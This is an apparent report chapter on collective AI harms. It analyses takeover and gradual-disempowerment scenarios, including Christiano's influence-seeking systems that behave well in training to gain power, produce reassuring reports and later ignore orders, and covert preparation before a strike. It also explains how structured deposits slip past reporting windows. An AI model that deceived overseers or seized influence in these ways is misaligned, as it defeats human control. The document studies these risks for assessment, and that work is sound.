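The same thing can happen with delegation to AI. Suppose 10,000 public offices can each save $50,000 by delegating their work. At some unknown number of delegations, the state loses the ability to work without AI, and restoring it costs $800 million. If every number from 1 to 10,000 is equally likely to be the critical one, each delegation adds an expected cost of $80,000. But the offices share that cost equally, so the one that delegates bears only $8 of it and gains $49,992 on average. If all 10,000 delegate, they save $500 million in total, which is $300 million less than the cost of restoring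 the state's ability to work without AI.

An office manager who understood all this would still have a reason to delegate, because refusing would cost her office $50,000 and reduce the chance of the collective loss by only 1 in 10,000. But if the offices could vote together on whether all of them should delegate, they would vote no.

### Whether an imperceptible contribution is wrong

Philosophers have long debated whether somebody like this manager does anything wrong. A famous example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Nefsky's version, from *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference that any one notch makes, but all thousand together cause excruciating pain. Each torturer can argue that the victim would have suffered just as much without him.

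Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky objects that this doesn't explain why an act that makes no difference should count as part of the harmful set.

In the New Statesman, the philosopher Jeff McMahan also describes Parfit's solution as "not uncontentious". One difficulty is whether turning a single victim's dial from zero to 1,000 is no worse than turning a thousand victims' dials up by one notch each. An assessor who multiplies a tiny harm by a large number of cases assumes that tiny harms add up in this way.

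Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that the torturers' acts do make a difference. He starts with a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time customers have bought 25. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so the expected effect of the purchase is one more chicken ordered. The same reasoning gives the $80,000 expected cost of a delegation.

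Kagan argues that the torturers case is impossible as described. Suppose we ask the victim after every notch whether he is in pain. If no notch felt different from the one before, he would give the same answer each time and still say "no" at notch 1,000. So at least one notch must make a difference he can feel, and each torturer risks being the one who turns it.

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, replies that in some cases an act has no chance of making a difference, and that in others the chance is too small to matter in practice. The office example shows why this objection is serious. Suppose the manager knew that the critical number was between 6,000 and 7,000 and that 9,000 other offices would delegate whatever she did. Her choice would then add no expected harm. Kagan accepts this implication for chickens: a shopper who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy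 one today could buy the 67th without causing any more suffering. His argument therefore implies that each contribution is wrong while the outcome is uncertain but acceptable once the harm is sure to happen anyway.

Nefsky herself thinks an act can help bring about an outcome without changing which outcome occurs. Many people think of voting this way. She concludes that we have an "imperfect" obligation in such cases, meaning we must do our part often enough, but not every time. The manager could meet this obligation by keeping enough work with her staff over a year, even though no particular delegation was wrong.

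But the help has to be of a kind that could affect the outcome. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) discusses another of Parfit's cases, in which ten thousand people can each give a pint of water to ten thousand thirsty men. If the only reason to give were to express solidarity, holding up a banner would do just as well. Similarly, publishing a statement of concern about AI dependence doesn't preserve any of an office's skills.

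The torturers gain nothing, whereas the offices save money. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) considers a version in which each torturer receives a clear benefit. If that benefit is worth the pain that one notch adds, the combined result is worth it too. If not, none of the individual acts was justified. By this test, the manager shouldn't delegate, because the $50,000 saving is less than the expected cost of $80,000. But the test works only if somebody can estimate how much harm each act adds.

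### Who should be responsible

Blame after the event is a poor way to control this kind of harm. If the critical number turns out to be 6,500 and 9,000 offices have delegated, each can truthfully say that the loss would have happened even if it had not delegated. It is better to assign duties in advance, while the critical number is unknown. The government could make delegation unattractive by charging each office the expected $80,000 for it, or it could require each office to decide a tenth of its claims by hand. The second rule fits Nefsky's view, because inspectors would judge a year's pattern instead of approving delegations one at a time.

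An office's share of the $800 million doesn't measure what its decision to delegate changed, so we can't just divide the total by the number of offices that delegated, though that would be simpler. Kagan rejects this kind of calculation. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems to have done well, although she could have gone elsewhere and saved somebody who died.

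Shared purpose is not a reliable basis for responsibility either. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky discusses, holds people accountable for the results of a project they knowingly join, even if their own part made no difference. The offices that delegate have no joint project, and Kutz calls the harms in such cases "unstructured".

The most practical approach is to look for somebody whose decision is large. Kahn noted that a business's decisions are usually larger than its customers', because each one anticipates what many customers will do. If a developer with 100 million conversations a day halved the rate of severe reality distortion potential, it would prevent 38,000 such conversations daily, which no user could do. A ministry that buys one system for 10,000 offices is in a similar position. Either can estimate the total harm before acting, as some environmental laws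 require planners to do. Competition weakens this argument somewhat, since a developer may say that users would move to a rival's more flattering model.

### Differences from patient accumulation

Harm at the ministry is easier to measure than harm from an agent that has a plan, because nobody at the ministry is hiding anything. A random sample of 10,000 claims can estimate a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The same method will work next year, because nobody is studying how to evade it, as the purchasing agent might.

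Limits also work better, because most offices would obey a cap on the share of claims they may delegate. People can still defeat a rule without meaning to. If the ministry counts a claim as decided by a person whenever a caseworker clicks "approve", busy caseworkers will approve claims without reading them, and their offices will still appear to comply with the cap.

Stopping the harm is harder, because there is no single agent to shut down. If one office gives up its AI system, 9,999 others keep using theirs, and if every office switches off its system at once, nobody can run the payments. The ministry has to keep the systems running while it retrains staff, returns tasks to them a few at a time, and checks that they can do the work unaided.

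## Placing each kind in takeover and gradual-disempowerment scenarios

The two best-known kinds of AI catastrophe seem to match the two kinds of harm. A *sudden takeover*, in which AI systems seize control quickly and openly, sounds like a decisive act. *Gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, sounds like cumulative harm.

Some takeover scenarios involve only a decisive act, and some gradual-disempowerment scenarios involve only accumulated small acts, but most scenarios combine the two. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI gradually and covertly prepares before it strikes. Several slow scenarios end in a sudden shock. An assessor who infers the kind of harm from a scenario's name will often describe only half of the pathway.

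### One source or many

Kasirzadeh comes close to making this match with her decisive and accumulative hypotheses. She compares them using systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a network spreads, grows through feedback and can push the whole network past a threshold. She finds three differences:

| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
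| Spread | Reaches almost every part of society | Follows particular routes, for example through finance or the media |
| Development | Accelerates in one direction | Disruptions interact and slowly wear down society's ability to recover |

Kasirzadeh's example of the decisive pathway is an old thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Computing power makes the AI better at getting more computing power, and each gain leaves people less able to stop it. She sees nothing that would limit the AI the way a shortage of prey eventually limits a growing population of predators.

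Even this pathway has many steps, so it counts as a decisive act only if they happen too fast for anyone to correct them. Otherwise it counts as a patient accumulation of small acts by the AI.

### A slow decline that ends in a cyberattack

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario for 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

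By 2040, fabricated recordings and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have linked household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Many people censor themselves because somebody might be watching. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs with separate technology and financial systems.

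Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, financial markets collapse and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people are too distrustful to help restore order. AI systems fail in hospitals and communication networks, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to join a common response.

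So the slow pathway ends in a large trigger event. Kasirzadeh writes elsewhere that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that has become fragile enough. But an attack that blacks out large parts of three continents would do enormous damage to a healthy society too, so an assessor could reasonably list it as a decisive act. If the attack is enough to cause the catastrophe by itself, the earlier decline made the catastrophe worse but wasn't necessary for it. A better test of her hypothesis would be a shock that most countries could absorb today, such as the failure of one regional grid.

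She also doesn't identify the attacker. It could be an AI agent, a government or a criminal group, and each would need its own threat model.

One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that no earlier civilisation was as tightly connected as ours, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that damage can spread everywhere, but it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent, and most economies were growing again by 2021.

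The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity makes the model more realistic than the paperclip story, and that researchers should study it with monitoring and computer simulations. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't yet help someone who has to write an assessment this year. She acknowledges that researchers still have to work out which signals would show that a society was close to the threshold.

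### A slow decline with no shock

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to AI catastrophe that needs no trigger event. It begins with two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and thought, so one that treats people badly enough eventually loses the workers, taxpayers or soldiers it needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the steering, but is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

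People earn money by working, and by spending it they decide much of what the economy produces. For more than a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do almost all mental work more cheaply, people lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence as customers.

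Competition pushes firms in this direction, because a firm that keeps close human oversight is slower and more expensive than its rivals. Expectations add to the pressure. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer train for it, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

Wages may be a poor warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before automation is complete. An assessor who relied on wages would see them rising until shortly before the collapse.

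Culture has always depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited its harm. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the behaviour spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

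Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce the law, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government with today's "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with AI would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and carried out the decisions.

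#### Why one institution may not rescue another

If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this shifts the burden onto the state, because people would then depend on the government for their income just as the government was coming to depend less on them. Protecting people from harmful AI-made culture raises the same difficulty, because the state would need the power to decide what they may see.

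Institutions can also influence the institutions that should constrain them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and favorable laws would then increase their profits further.

This can happen without a hostile AI, even if each system does what its user asks. Companies adopt AI to keep up with competitors, governments adopt it to keep up with other governments, and lonely people adopt it because it is patient. The result is unintended aggregate harm on the scale of a civilisation, and RAND's measure of who can settle a decision would detect part of it.

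Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but no longer decide where society is going. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can use the same resources more profitably. The economy could be growing in both cases, whereas Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario involves visible unemployment and unstable markets. Monitoring for instability might therefore give warning of that scenario but miss gradual disempowerment.

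The argument is strongest on incentives, which already exist. It is weaker on how much power people would lose because of them, since that depends on AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. If people remained essential to even a few important functions, they would keep some bargaining power.

### From gradual failure to a rapid break

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has a part on each kind of catastrophe and describes how one could turn into the other.

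The slow part concerns goals that are easy to measure. A political campaign can test many messages to see which one persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so society gets better at reaching measurable goals and relies on them more.

The measures then stop tracking what people care about. Police forces reduce reported crime, eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers mislead them about what the money achieves. People correct each measure as it fails, until the system is too complex for them to understand. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubts there would be a day when everyone agreed things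 had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

The benefits ministry has a similar problem, but an inspector could still find it by testing the caseworkers. Detection is harder in Christiano's scenario because the systems that report on society's health have learned to produce reassuring reports.

The other part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. Giving more power to systems that seem well behaved may only reward the appearance of good behavior. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but thinks it very plausibly would by default. At first they would be useful and look harmless. Some might fail early, like an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears.

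He thinks the move from the slow decline to a total loss of control could be a "rapid phase transition". It has five steps:

1. Society becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together.
2. Influence-seeking systems stop gaining from good behaviour, because they care more about what they would control after a breakdown.
3. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack makes a few systems go wrong.
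4. Those failures enlarge the shock, which puts more systems in conditions unlike their training, and frightened people make further mistakes.
5. When the disorder ends, the influence-seeking systems are still there and are too capable for people to remove.

A simple model shows how sharp the change could be. Suppose 100 automated systems keep a country running. One fails by itself, another fails once one system has failed, another once two have failed, and so on up to 99. The first failure then brings down all 100. Now suppose engineers strengthen the second system so that it fails only after two others have failed. The cascade then stops after the first failure, even though the average fragility of the systems has barely changed.

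If the cascade is too fast to correct, an assessor should list the whole cascade as one decisive act, and the war or storm that started it as only the trigger. The years beforehand are harder to classify. Each influence-seeking system gradually accumulates influence for itself, but the systems need no common plan. They could all turn against humans at about the same time because the same breakdown changed what was worth doing. Finding and stopping one of them would leave the others in place.

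Christiano also describes a version without visible destruction. Military leaders give an order, and the automated forces ignore it. The forces would have obeyed earlier, but nobody noticed when that changed. The leaders try to regain control, but their response relies on the same kind of systems.

He also points out that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may not have a medium-sized failure to warn them before one that is too large to survive.

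### Force in the slow scenarios

Many readers took Christiano's essay as an alternative to stories about robot armies. In the comments, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman objected that its wording misled them. He wrote that the AI systems in these scenarios end up controlling military force, and that people could not win a fight against them even if united. As an example of the misreading, he cited a Vox article that described the slow part as human irrelevance.

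Christiano agreed that he had not made the end state clear and that robot armies are important to the influence-seeking part. He added that control would probably fail before any army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail. In the slow part, he didn't expect robots to start killing people soon. He thought developers could probably train AI systems to avoid anything that would look unacceptable on video, but that the videos would still look fine after society had gone off course.

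But he expected a robot takeover to follow, perhaps within about a year. He also accepted that the period of decline might seem very short to an outside observer. "Gradual" therefore describes how the harm builds up, not how many years remain.

Shulman doubted that a partial loss of human control would last. In his view, people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would go on to lose almost everything. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful because they don't think aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions is enough to preserve human control. The disagreement is over whether people would use trustworthy AI to restore human control or whether every company and government would use it to compete harder with the others.

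Another commenter, Wei Dai, proposed a scenario in which a slow handover, made through many separate decisions, gives one AI the opportunity for a sudden betrayal. In this scenario, AI-run companies can merge more easily than human ones because copies of an AI have fewer disagreements to settle. Some countries forbid such mergers, but others permit them in order to gain an advantage, until a single AI runs a whole economy. That AI eventually becomes strong enough to turn against humanity, and does so. Christiano thought this would worsen the risks he had described without changing their broad outline.

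Personal forecasts differ widely. In the same discussion, Christiano said his median outcome was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. These are personal judgements about different questions, so an assessor shouldn't average them or treat either as a measured rate.

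### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out resistance. In his view, they include only positive feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same, and omit negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction against itself. People in these accounts become "relatively static onlookers" while their society declines.

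Jedlička has historical reasons to expect otherwise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, creative workers have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or freedom to it. Close contact with AI could divide people in the same way, with some becoming attached to AI companions and defending them, and others rebelling against systems that seemed to limit their choices.

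He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union's worker protections might soften the effect of job losses, and China's government can control how quickly AI spreads. The "global and permanent" loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would have to happen under all these systems.

People also react to what they expect, as when a false rumour causes a run on a healthy bank. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could transform society before anyone builds it. He calls this a "social singularity" and argues that it could redirect or even stop AI development.

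His claim about feedback goes too far. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and she discusses the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protests, regulation and countries' decisions to hold back would become less effective as AI-run security forces learned to prevent unrest and cautious countries fell behind. Still, neither work estimates how strong the resistance would be or when it would come, and the outcome could depend on both.

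Timing matters most. Suppose the caseworkers at the benefits ministry go on strike against the AI systems. In year three, payments stop and the minister has to negotiate. By year twelve, the ministry no longer needs the caseworkers, so payments continue even if they are just as angry. Jedlička's historical examples come from periods when employers and governments still depended on people, so they are better evidence about year three than year twelve. He also accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

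Resistance might change how a slow pathway ends without making it safer. Jedlička allows that gradual disempowerment could go on for a long time before a revolution suddenly interrupts it. He notes that upheavals are hard to predict, and cites threshold models in which one person's decision to act depends on how many others have acted. A civil conflict could restore human control, but it could also be the shock that starts Christiano's cascade. Jedlička gives no probabilities and doesn't claim to offer a complete method for building scenarios. His paper is most useful as a reason to include resistance and its possible outcomes in scenarios that would otherwise go directly from AI adoption to human helplessness.

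### Small decisions that lead to one disaster

The risk of a decisive catastrophe can also accumulate through many small decisions. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that each decision to develop or release a slightly more advanced AI system may add very little risk, while all of them together add a great deal.

If each release independently carries a 0.1% chance of a decisive catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 500 releases is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A regulator who approved any release with a risk below 1% would have approved all 500.

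This differs from cumulative harm, because hundreds of releases may do no damage before one causes the whole catastrophe. The risk builds up across releases, but counting the harm so far would not reveal it.

Vredenburgh uses such cases to criticise the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. The principle leaves open whether to judge one release or all 500. A single release looks acceptable because its benefits are large and its risk is tiny, but all 500 together look reckless. She doubts that politicians will judge the releases together, given their short-term thinking about climate change.

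Vredenburgh also argues that some hopes for avoiding a sudden catastrophe don't carry over to a slow one. She is responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who describe several ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In one, technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us. Vredenburgh replies that weaker AI could still make society fragile if enough institutions relied on it. In another, a serious accident persuades the public to support a ban. But a society that weakens slowly may have no serious accident until it is close to collapse.

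Her example is banks, which held less and less cash in reserve during decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortages didn't lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until reserves were too low everywhere.

Her definition of decisive risk is narrower than the one an assessor needs. She attributes it to agents who have centralised control and act intentionally, as in a nuclear war. A blackout that an AI agent caused by accident would fall outside that definition.

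### Separate harms that overwhelm a society together

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) explains how ordinary harms might combine into a catastrophe. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. The threat model has three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will do much more damage together than separately, and the total will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

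He sets out four ways in which one harm could leave society less able to deal with the rest:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience.
- Wealthy people could protect themselves from the damage and lose interest in fixing it.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

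A numerical example illustrates the second. Suppose a government can handle five major incidents a month, and cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and AI accidents each cause two. The government could deal with any two of these problems together, but all three produce six incidents a month. One goes unresolved each month, leaving a backlog of twelve after a year. Britain's health services similarly had little spare capacity during the worst periods of the Covid pandemic.

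In Bales's model, this process can start without a superintelligence. He assumes that many people and institutions still share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI seeks unlimited resources. His model is therefore relevant even to an assessor who finds the paperclip story far-fetched.

The process could nevertheless end in concentrated power. A few people, companies or governments might gain most of the benefits of AI, while damage elsewhere left nobody able to restrain them. They could then use surveillance and automated armies to stay in control. This would be a takeover by people, though the harms that made it possible might not have been part of a common plan. Bales also considers an outcome close to gradual disempowerment, in which competition leads the most powerful groups to hand over most of their decisions to AI.

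He aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, not that it is likely. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and mostly sets aside benefits such as better defences against cyberattacks. An assessor can use the mechanisms he describes to build a pathway, but not to estimate its probability.

### Where the match fails

The table classifies each scenario's build-up and ending separately, to test whether sudden takeover involves only a decisive act and whether gradual disempowerment involves only cumulative harm.

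| Scenario | Build-up | Ending | Does the match hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Little or none that people could correct | One AI rapidly takes control | Yes, if the steps are too fast to correct |
| Covert preparation | Patient accumulation by one AI | Open strike | No, because the takeover depends on earlier small steps |
| Perfect storm MISTER | Unintended aggregate harm | Cyberattack on three continents' power grids | No, because the trigger event may itself be a decisive act |
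| Gradual disempowerment | Unintended aggregate harm | No shock needed | Yes |
| Society pursues what it can measure | Unintended aggregate harm | No clear end point, though a takeover may follow | Yes for the decline, but not for a takeover that follows |
| Influence-seeking systems | Many AI systems each accumulate influence | Cascade of failures, or orders that nobody obeys | No, because slow accumulation leads to a sudden loss of control |
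| One AI runs an economy | Many separate decisions to let companies merge | The AI turns against humanity | No, because unplanned steps make a deliberate takeover possible |
| Polycrisis with concentrated power | Interacting harms that nobody planned as a whole | A small group gains lasting control | No, because cumulative harm ends in a takeover by people |
| Many slightly risky releases | Risk adds up, with little or no harm | One release causes a catastrophe | No, because a decisive act follows many small decisions |

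## Using salami-slicing fraud and structured deposits as precedents

Fraud investigators have long dealt with harm made up of acts too small to notice individually. Because money is easy to count, their cases show exactly how a limit failed and what a stricter one would have cost.

*Salami-slicing fraud* is theft in amounts so small that the victims don't notice or don't bother to complain. In the best-known story, a bank programmer rounds every customer's monthly interest down to the nearest cent and sends the leftover fractions to his own account. With a million accounts and an average of half a cent from each, he would collect $5,000 a month. But people usually tell the story without naming the bank, the programmer or a court case, and films such as *Superman III* and *Office Space* have spread it widely. The story explains the method well, but an assessor shouldn't cite it as evidence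 unless they can find the case behind it.

### Ten million dollars in charges under $10

A much better documented case is the one that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, brought in March 2010 against the company API Trade and fifteen others. According to the *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), the people behind these companies had put more than $10 million in unauthorised charges on more than 1.3 million credit and debit cards since at least 2006. The charges ranged from 20 cents to $10 and averaged about $7.70, and each card was usually charged only once.

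Few victims objected. Computerwoche's *FTC says scammers stole millions using virtual companies* reports that victims noticed only 78,724 of the charges, which it puts at $9.5 million on 1.35 million cards, slightly different from the FTC's totals. That is probably the number of complaints, since nobody can count the people who noticed a charge and let it go. If so, about 94% of the charges went uncontested. Customers who called the number on their statement reached a dead line or a recording, and nobody called them back.

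The fraudsters also split their own operation into many parts. They created more than a hundred fake merchants, each with a website, a phone number and an "owner" whose identity they had stolen. They recruited at least fourteen people in the United States, apparently through spam emails offering finance jobs, to set up the sixteen companies and wire the money abroad. The FTC's list of those companies includes at least 323 bank accounts.

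A running total for each card would therefore usually have stayed at or below $10. A total for each fake merchant would have averaged no more than about $100,000 over four years, which is unremarkable for a small shop. To find the $10 million total, somebody had to add up the charges from all the merchants and know that they belonged together. One clue was that the merchants' toll-free numbers forwarded to a mobile number registered in Belarus. Another was that the services used to set up the merchants were paid for with debit cards linked to the sixteen companies. The FTC had also received more than 1,000 complaints.

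The FTC had to show a "substantial" injury to consumers, but courts had already accepted that a small harm to many people can qualify.

On March 24, 2010, the court issued a *Preliminary Injunction with Asset Freeze and Other Equitable Relief*. The FTC said the order would stop the defendants' operations until the case was resolved, but the agency still didn't know who ran the scheme. At this stage a court considers whether the FTC is likely to win, so the amounts are allegations supported by declarations from an investigator and a card-processing company, not trial findings.

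### How US law deals with split deposits

*Structuring* means splitting a transaction into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. US banks must file a Currency Transaction Report with the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. Without a further rule, someone with $18,000 could avoid the report by making two $9,000 deposits on the same afternoon.

The *Aggregation* rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations closes this gap. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000, either paid in or paid out, within one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's US branches count toward the total. The *aggregation window*, the period over which separate acts are added up and compared with a limit, is one business day.

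The criminal offence has no such window. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans structuring a transaction to evade the reporting rules. The eCFR definition of structuring covers cash "in any amount", at one or more institutions and on one or more days. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

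A person who makes small deposits for months can commit the crime of structuring without ever triggering the automatic report. The deposits are criminal if the person knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it, and prosecutors must prove both. They don't have to prove that the cash came from a crime or that the person knew structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court required proof of that knowledge in 1994, but Congress then changed the law.

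Banks also look for evasion themselves. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) explains that a bank must file a Suspicious Activity Report on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a customer designed them to avoid the reporting rules. An amount close to the threshold isn't enough by itself, according to the October 2025 guidance described in Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025). (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the part of the Treasury that receives the reports.)

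The standard cash-reporting threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, when FinCEN renewed a stricter rule for some businesses near the Mexican border. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* reports that currency exchanges, cheque cashers and similar businesses in certain postal areas must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 1, 2027. FinCEN also encourages them to report customers who seem to be staying under $1,000. A lower threshold catches more transactions, but evaders can try to stay below that one too.

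The threshold may soon rise elsewhere. The *STREAMLINE Act*, as introduced in Congress, would raise it to $30,000. FinCEN's director said in July 2026 that officials might raise the reporting thresholds, but Roland (2026) reports in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that a related rule proposal didn't include an increase.

### Choosing the window

Suppose a customer deposits $9,900 in cash on each of 250 business days. The deposits total $2.475 million, but no day's total reaches $10,000, so the bank never has to file a Currency Transaction Report.

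Now suppose the bank adds its own limit of $50,000 over any 30 days. Five deposits come to $49,500 and the sixth raises the total to $59,400, so the customer crosses the new limit on the sixth business day.

A customer who learned of this limit could make five deposits every 30 days and bring in about $600,000 a year without crossing it. That is roughly a quarter of the original amount, so the second limit greatly reduces the evasion but doesn't end it. If the bank added a third limit of $200,000 over any 365 days, the customer would cross it in the fifth month. But the third limit would also flag honest people, such as a restaurant owner who deposits $2,000 in takings every business day.

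| Customer | $10,000 in one business day | $50,000 in 30 days | $200,000 in 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits $9,900 every business day | Never crossed | Crossed at deposit 6 | Crossed at deposit 21 |
| Deposits $9,900 five times every 30 days | Never crossed | Never crossed | Crossed at deposit 21, in the fifth month |
| Restaurant deposits $2,000 every business day | Never crossed | Never crossed | Crossed at deposit 101 |

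The bank could exempt the restaurant by comparing each customer's deposits with their past deposits, as statistical tests for drift do. But a customer who had deposited $9,900 every day since opening the account would then look normal too. Comparing the restaurant with other restaurants of its size would work better, if the bank has enough of them as customers.

A fixed window, unlike a rolling one, also lets a customer split deposits across its boundary. If the bank counted by calendar month, a customer could deposit $49,500 in the last week of January and another $49,500 in the first week of February, for a total of $99,000 in about two weeks, without exceeding the limit in either month. The legal one-day window has the same weakness, because $9,900 deposited just before closing on Tuesday and $9,900 deposited at opening on Wednesday fall on different business days.

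### What false alarms cost

Until 2019, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, could seize money involved in structuring even if its owner had earned it lawfully. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined the use of this power in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The report describes a random sample of 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014, in which agents had seized assets worth $55.3 million, mainly for structuring.

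The auditors dropped five cases that didn't belong in the sample and couldn't determine where the money came from in another 23. They found an illegal source or some other illegal activity in 26 of the remaining 278 cases, and neither in the other 252, or 91%. The 91% is a share of cases, and a few large criminal cases could make the share of lawfully earned dollars much lower. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million without showing that the owners had done anything wrong beyond the alleged structuring.

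Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. An owner might deposit cash whenever the till reached $9,500 because the insurance covered no more than $10,000. In 54 investigations owners gave realistic explanations or defences, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that agents had considered them. Agents usually interviewed owners only after seizing the money. Only one of the 252 owners took her case to a judge's ruling, and the judge dismissed the government's claim because it was filed late.

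Whether these cases were false alarms depends on what the seizures were for. Some of the owners probably did split their deposits to avoid the report, which is a crime wherever the money came from. But the seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and by that standard 231 of the 278 cases (83%) were false alarms.

Investigators chose these cases, so the rate doesn't apply to every suspicious deposit. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, which the government could settle quickly and with little work. Agencies also had a financial incentive, since the government kept $57.5 million from structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015 and had agreed to share $25.3 million of it with the other agencies that took part. Neither incentive gave agents much reason to check whether an alarm was false.

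In October 2014 the IRS changed its policy to stop seizing lawfully earned money for structuring, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015, although the number had already been falling. Congress went further in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

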